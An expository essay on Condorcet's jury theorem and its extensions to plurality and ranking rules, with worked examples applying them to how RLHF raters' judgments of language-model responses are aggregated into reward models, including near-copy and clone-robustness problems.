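# Jury theorems and rating tasks with more than one yes-or-no question

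## What does the jury theorem assume, and what are raters asked?

The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It is a result in probability theory about groups that vote on a question with a right answer. The standard example is a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. If each juror is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and a very large jury is almost certain to be right. Political theorists use the theorem to argue that democracies can make good decisions.

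People also cite the theorem in debates about artificial intelligence. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots, ask people to judge the models' responses and then train the models on those judgments. These people are called raters, or in some papers annotators or labelers. A single rater can be careless or mistaken, and developers would like to think that many raters together are more reliable. Whether Condorcet's theorem supports that view depends on how closely a rater's task resembles a juror's.

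### Condorcet's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. A group of n voters chooses between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter votes for one option, and the option with more than half of the votes wins. The number n is odd, so that no tie can occur. The theorem has two premises about the voters:

- Independence: the events "voter 1 is correct", "voter 2 is correct" and so on are statistically independent, so news that some voters were right carries no information about the others.
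- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, and p is greater than one half.

Two conclusions follow. The probability of a correct majority rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

Suppose each of three voters is right with probability p = 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly more often than a single voter. Adding two voters to any odd-sized group can change the result only if the group had split by a single vote. The new voters correct a wrong majority if the correct option was one vote behind and both of them are right. They overturn a right majority if the correct option was one vote ahead and both of them are wrong. The first case is p/(1 − p) times as likely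 as the second. This ratio is 1.5 when p is 0.6 and exceeds 1 whenever p exceeds one half, so each added pair makes the majority more likely to be right.

The convergence to 1 comes from the law of large numbers, under which the share of correct votes settles near p as votes accumulate. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, illustrate the law with a fair coin, which might well land heads 60 times in 100 tosses but would land heads about 530 times in 1,000. If p is 0.6, the majority is wrong only when the share of correct votes falls ten percentage points below the expected 60 percent. That happens fairly often among 11 voters and almost never among 1,001.

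List and Goodin also calculated how quickly the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With a competence of 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.753 among 11 voters, 0.926 among 51 and 0.979 among 101. With a competence of 0.51, the probabilities for the same groups are only 0.527, 0.557 and 0.580, and even with 1,001 voters the probability is only 0.737. When competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 101 voters has a competence of 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.021.

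Mathematicians have since relaxed the premise of equal competence. If average competence stays above one half, the probability of a correct majority still approaches 1 as the group grows, although it can fall along the way when a newcomer is much less competent than the existing members. The restriction to two options is easier to overlook because it is part of the set-up. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists it among the original assumptions, along with the requirement that each voter select exactly one option.

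### The correctness standard

The theorem also assumes a correctness standard, which is a fact independent of the vote that makes one answer right. In a trial, this is what the defendant did. List and Goodin contrast this view of voting with a procedural one, on which an outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. On the procedural view, a majority cannot be mistaken about the outcome, so a jury theorem has no reliability to measure.

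The standard need not be something people can simply observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of logicians voting on whether an argument is valid, climate scientists predicting a temperature, and a parliament deciding whether to spend more on health. In the parliament's case, the right answer depends partly on facts about values. Some philosophers doubt that such facts exist, but a standard that a society has constructed for itself is enough for the theorem, provided that it was in place before the vote.

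A question can also leave unclear which standard makes an answer correct. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, uses the example of the 2016 British referendum on membership of the European Union. If voters are asked whether they "prefer" to remain, the question is about their preferences. Whether membership is "better" and whether it is "better for the UK" are two further questions. Each might have a correct answer, and the answers might differ. The question on the ballot paper was what the country "should" do. Somebody has to settle what such a question means before anyone can call a vote on it correct.

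### What raters do

Raters work in several formats, which can be compared using one prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt "would universal basic income help the us economy?" in its set on contested subjects. (A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn.) Suppose a model has produced four responses. Response A sets out arguments on both sides and draws no conclusion. B cites trials of the policy and concludes that it would probably help. C argues that it would discourage work. D is two friendly sentences about how economists disagree. The responses a rater sees for one prompt are called the choice set.

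| Format | What the rater is asked | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which is better, A or B? | 2 |
| Choice with a tie | Is A better, is B better, or are they equally good? | 3 |
| Choice with strength | Is A much better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or much worse than B? | 5 |
| Picking the best | Which of the four is best? | 4 |
| Ranking | What is the order of the four, from best to worst? | 24 |
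| Score | How good is A, from 1 to 7? | 7 |
| Yes-or-no label | Does A contain an invented fact? | 2 |

The plain choice between two responses looks most like a verdict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such choices for an early assistant. Workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The interface let workers record how strong their preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the comparisons with the weakest preferences. They treated the rest as two-way choices of equal weight. The two-way format was therefore partly a result of the filtering, which removed comparisons where a worker saw almost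 no difference between the replies.

Other projects let raters do more than choose one of two responses. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters could mark either response as better, declare a tie, say that both were bad, or say that they could not judge. They had a reference answer and were told to put correctness first, so their task had a much clearer standard than most. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters used the five-point scale in the table to indicate which reply they would prefer to receive.

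Strength of preference is hard to measure reliably. Ten of the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they favored the same response only 68% of the time. The "slightly better" judgments were the unstable ones, so the researchers tested models on the "much better" judgments alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports using raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference in training. The gain on a standard benchmark was 0.6 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

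Raters give more information per reading of the prompt when they compare more responses at once. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had labelers compare sets of two and sets of four samples. They found significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in a similar way and tried to be consistent. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had OpenAI's labelers rank between four and nine responses at a time. When the researchers evaluated their models, the same labelers also scored responses from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response broke a constraint in the instruction.

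Some projects combine formats. Raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first scored each response alone for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compared responses side by side. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses per prompt by personal preference. They also rated criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). OpenAI used the rankings to look for changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The basic-income prompt comes from this project.

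### How ratings train a reward model

Most of these judgments are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides this training method into four steps. First, raters judge responses. Second, if several raters judged the same response, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer needs the reward model because no group of raters could judge every response the language model might write.

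In the usual set-up, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes it, each item of training data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The reward model assigns scores r(A) and r(B), and the difference between them determines how probable it is that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same score. The rater prefers a response that leads by one point with a probability of 73%, and one that leads by two points with a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

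A ranking has to go through the same formula, so Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into pairs. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. To avoid this, they processed all pairs from one prompt together. These pairs were strongly correlated, as one would expect of judgments one person made in one sitting.

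Laboratories still train on preferences. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Google's 2026 training-data summary for Gemma 4 both include "human-preference data" in the later stage of training. These descriptions are only a few words long, so details about formats come mostly from research papers. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model.

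### Why anyone applies the theorem to ratings

In one of the views of rating that Coyne distinguishes, a rating is evidence about which response is better. If so, many ratings should be better evidence than one. Coyne cites Condorcet's theorem for this point, but notes reasons to doubt that it always holds.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues similarly hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with more thorough checks. They largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they checked the workers' writing instead of their choices. At first, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two matched only about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who screened their labelers and gave them detailed instructions, found that the labelers agreed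 with one another 72.6% of the time.

Such figures do not establish how competent raters are, because very different situations can produce the same figure. Suppose that two raters judge independently and that each is right with probability p on every comparison. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6% then fits a competence of either about 0.84 or about 0.16. It also fits a set of comparisons with no right answers, on each of which 84% of people favor the same response. Telling these cases apart requires a standard of correctness, and it is unclear what that would be for the basic-income prompt. Whether trials of the policy reduced employment is a factual question, but whether a balanced response is better than one that takes a position is harder to classify. Hitzig and colleagues observe that on such prompts people are "rarely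 just judging whether an answer is correct".

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss the same difficulty in a larger setting in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They consider the argument that the public should decide how AI systems behave because a large electorate would find the right norms more reliably than a few experts. They reply that a defender of expert rule could apply the theorem to a panel of experts. They also reply that the theorem presupposes an objective fact about which norms are right, whereas uncertainty about whether such facts exist is part of why people call for public input. The second reply seems to me more serious for ratings, because a developer can recruit better raters, but that doesn't help if there is no fact for them to identify.

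 Independence and panel size raise separate problems, because shared instructions or shared evidence can mislead a whole panel at once, however simple the question.

Even if one response about basic income is the best, a rater's position differs from a juror's. A juror chooses between two verdicts, and that vote counts once. A rater may have to compare four or nine responses, and a developer may split a ranking of nine into 36 comparisons and train on all of them. Jurors also all answer the same question, but raters' instructions vary. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to work out what the writer of the prompt wanted, OpenAI asked participants for their own preference, and Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, so two people who both chose response A may have been answering different questions.

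## Does the theorem survive when there are more than two options?

In 1997 the political philosopher David Estlund objected to arguments built on Condorcet's theorem because the theorem "assumes there are only two alternatives". He saw no reason to think that most important democratic decisions come down to two options. List and Goodin quote this objection and try to answer it. They also cite the political scientist William Riker, who pointed out that whoever cuts a long list down to two can influence which option wins.

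The objection matters at least as much for ratings. A rater who must pick the best of four responses has three wrong options and may well be right less than half the time. In a vote between two options, a large group of raters with accuracy that low would almost certainly choose the wrong one.

### A jury theorem for plurality voting

List and Goodin keep most of Condorcet's set-up. Voters judge independently, they all have the same probabilities of voting for each option, and exactly one option is correct. But there are now k options, and the plurality rule replaces majority rule, so the option with the most votes wins even if it has less than half of them. Call the probability of a vote for the correct option p₁ and the probabilities for the wrong options p₂ to pₖ. If p₁ is larger than each of the others, two things follow:

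- The correct option is more likely than any other option to win.
- The probability that the correct option wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows without limit.

The proof of the first proposition pairs each result in which a wrong option wins with one in which the correct option wins. Suppose that each of 11 voters picks the correct option with probability 0.40, its main rival with probability 0.35 and a third option with probability 0.25. In one possible result, the rival gets five votes, the correct option four and the third option two. Swapping the totals of the top two gives the correct option five votes and the rival four. There are equally many ways to distribute the votes among the 11 people in both results, so their relative likelihood depends only on the probabilities of the individual votes. The swap replaces one factor of 0.35 with a factor of 0.40, which makes the new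 result 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14, times as likely as the old one. If the rival had won by eight votes to one, the swap would replace seven such factors, and the new result would be about 2.5 times as likely.

Every result in which the rival wins has exactly one partner of this kind, and the partner is more likely. Adding up all the pairs shows that the correct option is more likely to win than the rival. The same argument applies to every other wrong option.

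The second proposition rests on the law of large numbers, as Condorcet's own theorem does. In a large group, the three vote shares settle near 40, 35 and 25 percent. If every share is less than 2.5 percentage points from its expected value, the correct option wins, because it has more than 37.5 percent of the vote and each of the others has less. As the group grows, the probability that all three shares are that close approaches 1. A smaller gap between the two leading options requires a larger group for the same probability of success, but the probability still approaches 1 for any gap above zero.

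Under the first proposition, the correct option is the most likely winner, but it can still be unlikely to win. Suppose each of 11 voters chooses the correct option with probability 0.34 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.33. The correct option then wins with probability 0.268, and each wrong option with probability 0.245. In the remaining cases the vote ends in a tie for first place, which List and Goodin count as a failure. A single voter would be right more often, with probability 0.34.

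Ties also complicate the claim that larger groups do better. If three people vote independently, each choosing the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong options with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option needs at least two votes to win outright. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is lower than the 0.40 of a single voter. In 21% of cases each option gets one vote. If the group settles these ties by drawing lots, it is right with probability 0.422, slightly more often than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that plurality voting becomes steadily more reliable as the group grows. This example shows that the conjecture needs a rule for ties, such as drawing lots.

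### Why competence below one half can be enough

When there are two options, the majority of the 101 voters with a competence of 0.4 is right with probability 0.021. If there are three options instead, and each voter chooses the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins with probability 0.692, even though the voters are no more competent. This is because it now needs more votes than each wrong option separately, rather than more than all the wrong votes combined. On average it gets about 40 of the 101 votes, against 35 for its strongest rival.

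This result depends on the change of voting rule. If a decision required more than half of all votes, the correct option would win with probability 0.021, and the group would usually reach no decision.

If there are k possible responses and wrong votes are spread evenly among the incorrect ones, the theorem holds for any competence above 1/k, or 25% when there are four responses. If wrong votes are spread unevenly, the condition is stricter, because voters must be more likely to choose the correct response than the most popular wrong one.

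List and Goodin repeated their calculations of group reliability for larger numbers of options. The table gives some of the results and lists the correct option's probability first.

| Probability of a vote for each option | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.965 |
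| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 | about 1 |

The first two rows differ so much because chance can easily wipe out a small lead. With 1,001 voters and probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35 for the two leading options, the correct option is ahead by 50 votes on average. The standard deviation of that lead, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about 27 votes. With probabilities of 0.34 and 0.33, the average lead is only 10 votes and the standard deviation is about 26.

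In one of List and Goodin's comparisons, a group of 51 voters is more reliable with three options than with two, but the correct option also has a larger lead in the three-option case. With two options and a competence of 0.51, the group is right with probability 0.557, and the correct option leads by 2 percentage points. When there are three options, with probabilities of 0.50 for the correct one and 0.30 and 0.20 for the others, the lead is 20 points and the group is right with probability 0.937. The comparison therefore doesn't show that extra options make a group more reliable. List and Goodin note that a competence above one half is a more stringent demand when there are more options.

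The comparison is fairer when the lead is the same. Two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 also give a lead of 20 points, and a majority vote of 51 people is then right with probability 0.926, almost the same as the 0.937 for three options. Adding a third option that almost nobody chooses does not help either. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the correct option wins among 51 voters with a probability of only about 0.51.

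Extra options therefore help only to the extent that they split the votes for wrong answers. They can do harm if they take votes from the correct answer, as a near-copy of it would.

### Do the voting rules do equally well?

Plurality voting uses only each voter's first choice. A rater who ranks four responses provides much more information, and there are several ways to use it. List and Goodin compared plurality with four rules that need full rankings:

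- The pairwise rule picks the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes.
- The Borda rule picks the option with the highest Borda score, its total of pairwise wins added up across voters.
- The Hare rule removes the option with the fewest first places, recounts the ballots without it, and repeats this until one option is left.
- The Coombs rule works like the Hare rule but removes the option with the most last places.

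To compare them, List and Goodin needed the probability of every possible ranking, but their theorem gives only the probabilities of first choices. They filled the gap with an urn model. For example, 40% of the balls might carry the name of the correct option and 30% the name of each of two wrong options. The voter draws a ball and puts the option it names in first place, then removes all the balls with that name and draws again for second place. The probability of ranking the correct option first and a particular wrong option second is therefore 0.40 × 0.30/0.60 = 0.20. With those two options swapped, the probability is 0.30 × 0.40/0.70 = 0.171.

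Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, although List and Goodin do not use the name. It extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. A voter ranks option 1 above option 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log p₁ and log p₂ as the scores.

For groups of 51 voters, List and Goodin obtained the following probabilities that the correct option is the only winner. Their main table and their appendix differ slightly on three of these figures. The appendix is probably right, since its figure for plurality matches their separate calculation for the same case.

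| Probability of each first choice | Plurality | Borda | Pairwise | Hare | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0.51, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.666 | 0.760 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.338 | 0.360 | 0.348 | 0.369 | 0.372 |
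| 0.335, 0.3325, 0.3325 | 0.311 | 0.326 | 0.315 | 0.338 | 0.339 |

List and Goodin conclude that all five rules track the truth about equally well once a group has 50 or so members, and that people can therefore choose among them on other grounds, such as fairness or simplicity. They add that Hare and Coombs seem marginally better than the rest.

This is a reasonable reading of the table for an election with thousands of voters, but for a panel of raters the differences are larger than they look. With first-choice probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality voting among 51 people is right with probability 0.666, and the Borda rule reaches that probability with 31 people. With probabilities of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.24, plurality fails in 2.8% of cases and Borda in 0.6%.

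Some of the differences between the rules come from ties rather than errors. When 11 people vote with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, plurality finds the correct option with probability 0.419 and Coombs with probability 0.539. But plurality produces no single winner in more than a fifth of these votes, while Coombs almost always produces one. Among votes with a single winner, both rules are right 54% of the time. The slight advantage of Coombs in the last two rows of the table also comes from ties, because Coombs does no better than Borda there once ties are set aside. With 51 voters and the same probabilities, however, the rules differ even among votes with a single winner, where plurality is right 71% of the time and Borda 79%.

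A more basic problem is that the urn model favors agreement among the rules. If the correct option is the most likely first choice, the formula p₁/(p₁ + p₂) also makes each voter more likely than not to rank it above any given rival. In the model, voters who are competent at picking the best option are therefore also competent at comparing pairs, which need not be true of real voters.

Suppose that there are three responses, X, Y and Z, and that X is correct but people either love or hate it. Each voter has a 40% chance of ranking them X, Y, Z, a 35% chance of ranking them Y, Z, X, and a 25% chance of ranking them Z, Y, X. The first-choice probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so plurality voting among 1,001 people picks X with probability 0.965, as before. But each voter has a 60% chance of preferring Y to X, so the pairwise rule will almost certainly pick Y in a group of that size. So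 will the Borda rule, since 100 voters give Y an average of 135 pairwise wins, against 85 for Z and 80 for X. The Hare rule removes Z, whose supporters then move to Y. The Coombs rule removes X first, because 60% of voters put it last. If Y were correct instead, only the four ranking rules would succeed.

List and Goodin acknowledge that their calculations strictly speaking prove nothing, that the urn model is one of many ways to derive rankings, and that they did not study strategic voting. Limited computing power also kept them to three options and 71 voters. Their proof for plurality voting does not depend on these calculations, but their claim that the rules are roughly equivalent does, and it holds only for voters whose rankings resemble draws from the urn.

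### When a wrong option is the most popular

By the law of large numbers, a very large group of independent voters using the plurality rule will almost certainly choose the likeliest vote, even if it is wrong. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, mainly study voters who copy their neighbors, but they also derive the limits for independent voters. As the group grows, the correct option's probability of winning approaches 1 if it is the likeliest vote and 0 if some wrong option is likelier. If the correct option ties for likeliest, so that r options are equally likely, the probability approaches 1/r.

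With more than two options, the competence required depends on how likely voters are to choose the most popular wrong option. A competence of 0.30 is enough if no wrong option has a probability above 0.25, but 0.45 is too low if one wrong option has a probability of 0.50.

This could happen with ratings. Suppose a user asks how a tax deduction works, and a model produces four responses. One is correct but terse, one is long, confident and well organized but wrong about the rule, and two are visibly poor. Each rater has a 35% chance of checking the rule, and everyone who checks picks the correct response. Raters who don't check go by style, picking the long one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

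Each rater then votes for the correct response with probability 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.415, and for the fluent one with probability 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455. A single rater is right far more often than the 25% expected from random guessing, but adding raters makes the result worse. The correct response wins with probability of about 0.31 when there are 101 raters and about 0.08 when there are 1,001.

Now suppose that raters check the rule 40% of the time. Each rater votes for the correct response with probability 0.46 and for the fluent one with probability 0.42. Among 1,001 raters, the correct response wins with a probability of about 0.91. This small increase in checking reverses the outcome because the break-even point, 37.5%, lies between the two cases. A developer in this position would gain much more from getting a few more raters to check the rule than from hiring hundreds more who work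 as before.

The developer could not tell from the votes alone which of the two situations applies. Goodin and Estlund, in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, observe that if 60% of a large group favors one of two options, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40. With four responses, vote shares of 46, 42, 6 and 6 percent estimate how likely raters are to pick each one, but any of the four could be correct. The developer would need outside evidence to tell which, such as a check by someone who knows the tax rule.

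The condition applies to each question separately, so good average performance over many prompts is not enough. For two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem that allows for misleading questions. As the group grows, the group's reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. Braha and de Aguiar's limits lead to a similar conclusion for many options. If the correct response is the most popular on 800 of 1,000 prompts and a wrong response is the most popular on the other 200, a very large panel gets about 80% of the prompts right, and adding more raters does not raise that figure.

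### How many voters does it take?

List and Goodin take the probabilities of the votes as given. Chierichetti and Kleinberg (2011), in *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives*, ask how voters with limited evidence could vote with suitable probabilities. They imagine an experimenter who has several urns with different mixtures of blue and red marbles and puts one of them on a table. Each voter draws a marble, looks at its color in private, puts it back and votes on which urn it is.

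Suppose there are five urns, each with four marbles, of which zero, one, two, three or four are blue and the rest are red. A blue marble is the best evidence for the all-blue urn, and a red marble is the best evidence for the all-red urn. If everyone votes for the urn that best fits the marble, the three mixed urns get no votes, however many people vote, so adding voters doesn't help the group recognize a mixed urn. Each person responds sensibly to the evidence, but List and Goodin's condition fails for three of the five answers.

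Chierichetti and Kleinberg prove that voters can overcome this by following a random rule under which they sometimes vote for an urn other than the one their marble favors. With a well-designed rule, the correct urn is the most likely vote, whichever urn is on the table. Goertz (2019) proves a related jury theorem for large plurality elections in which voters have common interests and each receives an imprecise private signal.

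Hedging requires a great many voters. Let n be the number of urns, ε the smallest difference between two urns in their share of blue marbles, and η the probability of failure that the group is willing to accept. Chierichetti and Kleinberg show that the necessary number of voters grows in proportion to

n³ × (1/ε²) × log(1/η)

This is a lower bound for the hardest cases, so no way of turning colors into votes can do fundamentally better on them. If the urns are evenly spaced, ε is roughly 1/n and the number of voters needed grows with the fifth power of n, so doubling the number of urns multiplies the number of voters by about 32. The best rule spreads the votes over many urns, which leaves the correct one with a share of roughly 1/n. Its votes exceed those of the neighboring urns by a fraction of only about 1/n², so detecting its lead reliably takes a very large number of votes.

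More expressive ballots largely solve this problem. If each voter may divide one vote among several urns, the factor n³ disappears. Chierichetti and Kleinberg show that nearly the same would hold for full rankings if a conjecture about rankings, which they leave unproved, is true. When evidence is this weak, the form of the ballot matters far more than List and Goodin's table suggests.

Raters usually have much more information than the color of a marble, so the bound does not estimate how many raters a developer needs. It is most relevant when a choice set contains many responses that differ slightly and each rater notices only one or two of their features. Raters are also not hedging when they follow their instructions and pick the response that seems best to them.

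When the correct option has a comfortable lead, adding options costs little. Karge and Rudolph (2022), in *The More the Worst-Case-Merrier*, assume that a vote for the correct option is more probable than a vote for any particular wrong one by at least a fixed margin, Δp. To be right with a probability of at least P among m options, it is then enough to have

(2/Δp²) × ln(2(m − 1)/(1 − P))

voters, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a margin of 0.10 and a target of 95%, this comes to 958 voters for four options and 1,154 for nine. Halving the margin to 0.05 raises the figure for four options to 3,830. The formula is also cautious. For the case with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it calls for 3,791 voters to reach a reliability of 0.965, which List and Goodin's exact calculation gives for 1,001.

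The two results are compatible because Chierichetti and Kleinberg's hard cases have no fixed margin. Each added urn makes the correct one harder to tell from its neighbors, so its lead shrinks. Similarly, how much harder a ninth response makes a rater's task depends on how closely it resembles the best of the other eight.

### Voters who differ in competence

Raters are unlikely to be equally good, but List and Goodin's proof assumes that all voters have the same probabilities. They suggested that the result might extend to unequal voters, and Karge and Rudolph proved that it does. In their version, the probability of a correct result approaches 1 if the average probability of a vote for the correct option exceeds the average for every wrong option by a fixed margin. Some voters may be incompetent or even malicious, as long as the others make up for them. The theorem also covers approval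 voting, in which people may vote for as many options as they like.

The margin must not shrink toward zero as the group grows. A developer who expands a panel by hiring less and less careful raters could violate this condition, even if every new rater is slightly better than chance.

Adding a much less competent member can make a group less reliable. When competence varies, a larger group can also be less reliable than a smaller one with the same average competence. Suppose five people choose between two options, and three are always right while two are always wrong. Their average competence is 0.6, and the majority is certain to be right. If 101 people each have a competence of 0.6, the average is the same, but the majority is right with probability 0.979. Karge and Rudolph prove that such reversals can occur at any group size, so the average competence of two panels is not enough to infer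 that the larger one is more reliable.

All of these results assume that voters judge independently. Karge's *Bridging Dependence* allows voters to sometimes copy an opinion leader, which for raters might be a web page that many of them consult. For 100 voters choosing among five options with an average margin of 0.3, Karge's formula gives a probability of at least 0.96 that the result is correct if nobody copies the leader. This lower bound falls to 0.48 if each voter copies the leader 10% of the time and the leader is right half of the time. For the probability to approach 1 in large groups whatever the leader does, the rate of copying must stay below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the margin. That limit is 23% for a margin of 0.3, but less than 5% for a margin of 0.05, like that between 0.40 and 0.35 in List and Goodin's example.

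## What if several responses are equally good, nearly identical or all bad?

The jury theorem for plurality voting assumes that exactly one option is correct. It also takes the options as given. List and Goodin note that it matters who sets the agenda, but they leave the question aside. Both assumptions suit a trial, where the law fixes two verdicts in advance. The responses a rater compares usually come from a language model, which may produce the same answer twice in different words, several good answers, or only bad ones. Adding a response can change which one wins, even if no rater changes their mind about the others.

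### Near-copies

Suppose a model has produced one good response and two poor ones. Each rater picks the good one with probability 0.40 and each poor one with probability 0.30, so the good response almost certainly wins in a large panel. If a fourth response repeats the good one with a few words changed, the raters who like the good response split evenly between the two versions. Each version is then picked with probability 0.20, while each poor response stays at 0.30. Among 1,001 raters, each version gets about 200 votes and each poor response about 300. The standard deviation of that gap is about 22 votes, so a poor response is almost certain to win.

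The theorem remains true, but its conditions no longer hold. If both versions count as correct, there is more than one correct option. If only the original counts, each rater is more likely to choose a particular poor response than the correct one. The raters are as good as before at telling good responses from poor ones, so the competence the theorem requires depends on the set of responses as well as the raters.

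Under plurality voting, a response with one such copy can still win only if it had more than twice the votes of its strongest rival before the copy was added. Copies of a wrong response help the correct one by splitting the wrong response's votes. In the earlier tax example, a fluent but wrong response had a vote probability of 0.455 and the correct one 0.415. If the model had written the fluent response twice, each version would have had about 0.23, and a large panel would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

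The urn, or Plackett–Luce, model predicts a different result. If 40 of 100 balls carry the name of the good response, its copy adds another 40, so each version has 40 of 140. Each good version then gets a predicted share of about 0.29 and each poor response about 0.21, so one of the good versions still wins. In this model, adding a copy of the best response never causes a worse one to overtake it. List and Goodin used the model to compare voting rules, so their comparison could not have revealed this problem.

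Economists object to this kind of prediction with the example of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its color. The model predicts that the commuter will now drive a third of the time, but a commuter who doesn't care about color will still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses. In the raters' case, the model predicts that the combined share of the good versions will rise from 40% to 57%. For that to happen, more than a quarter of the people who preferred a poor response would have to switch to the good one merely because it appeared twice.

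The prediction is more plausible when the two good responses differ in wording and structure, because a rater who misses the merits of one may notice those of the other and still choose well. Real choice sets probably fall between the two cases, and a developer can't determine where from vote totals alone.

Full rankings can solve the problem. If every rater ranks the two versions next to each other, each version's pairwise votes against the poor responses stay the same, and the pairwise rule picks one of the good versions. The Hare rule removes one version first and passes its votes to the other. The Borda rule protects less well, which matters because the usual way of training a reward model orders responses much as the Borda rule does.

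### Making reward models robust to copies

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of an option does not change which option wins, except that one copy may replace another. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt this idea to reward models. They call a training method robust if adding a response similar enough to an existing one changes the scores only slightly. They prove that the standard method, which fits Bradley–Terry scores with a penalty on large scores, is not robust.

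The standard method ranks responses by how often they win on average against the other responses in the data. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response P to Q, 75 prefer P to R, and 90 prefer Q to R. P has 135 pairwise wins and Q has 130. If the data also contain a near-copy of R, P gains another 75 wins and Q another 90, so Q leads by 220 to 210. Adding a near-copy of the weakest response has moved Q above P, even though 60 raters still prefer P to Q.

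This can happen only if raters disagree in ways that a single set of scores cannot describe. Under a single Bradley–Terry model, P would beat R more often than Q does, because P beats Q. Procaccia and colleagues point out that when there is only one rater and that rater fits the model, the estimated scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others. They treat all possible responses as points in a space and weight each response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the near-copies divide the remaining 0.42. In the example with P, Q and R, the two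 versions of R would share roughly the weight that R had alone, and P would still lead. They prove that the weighted method is robust if each rater values similar responses similarly.

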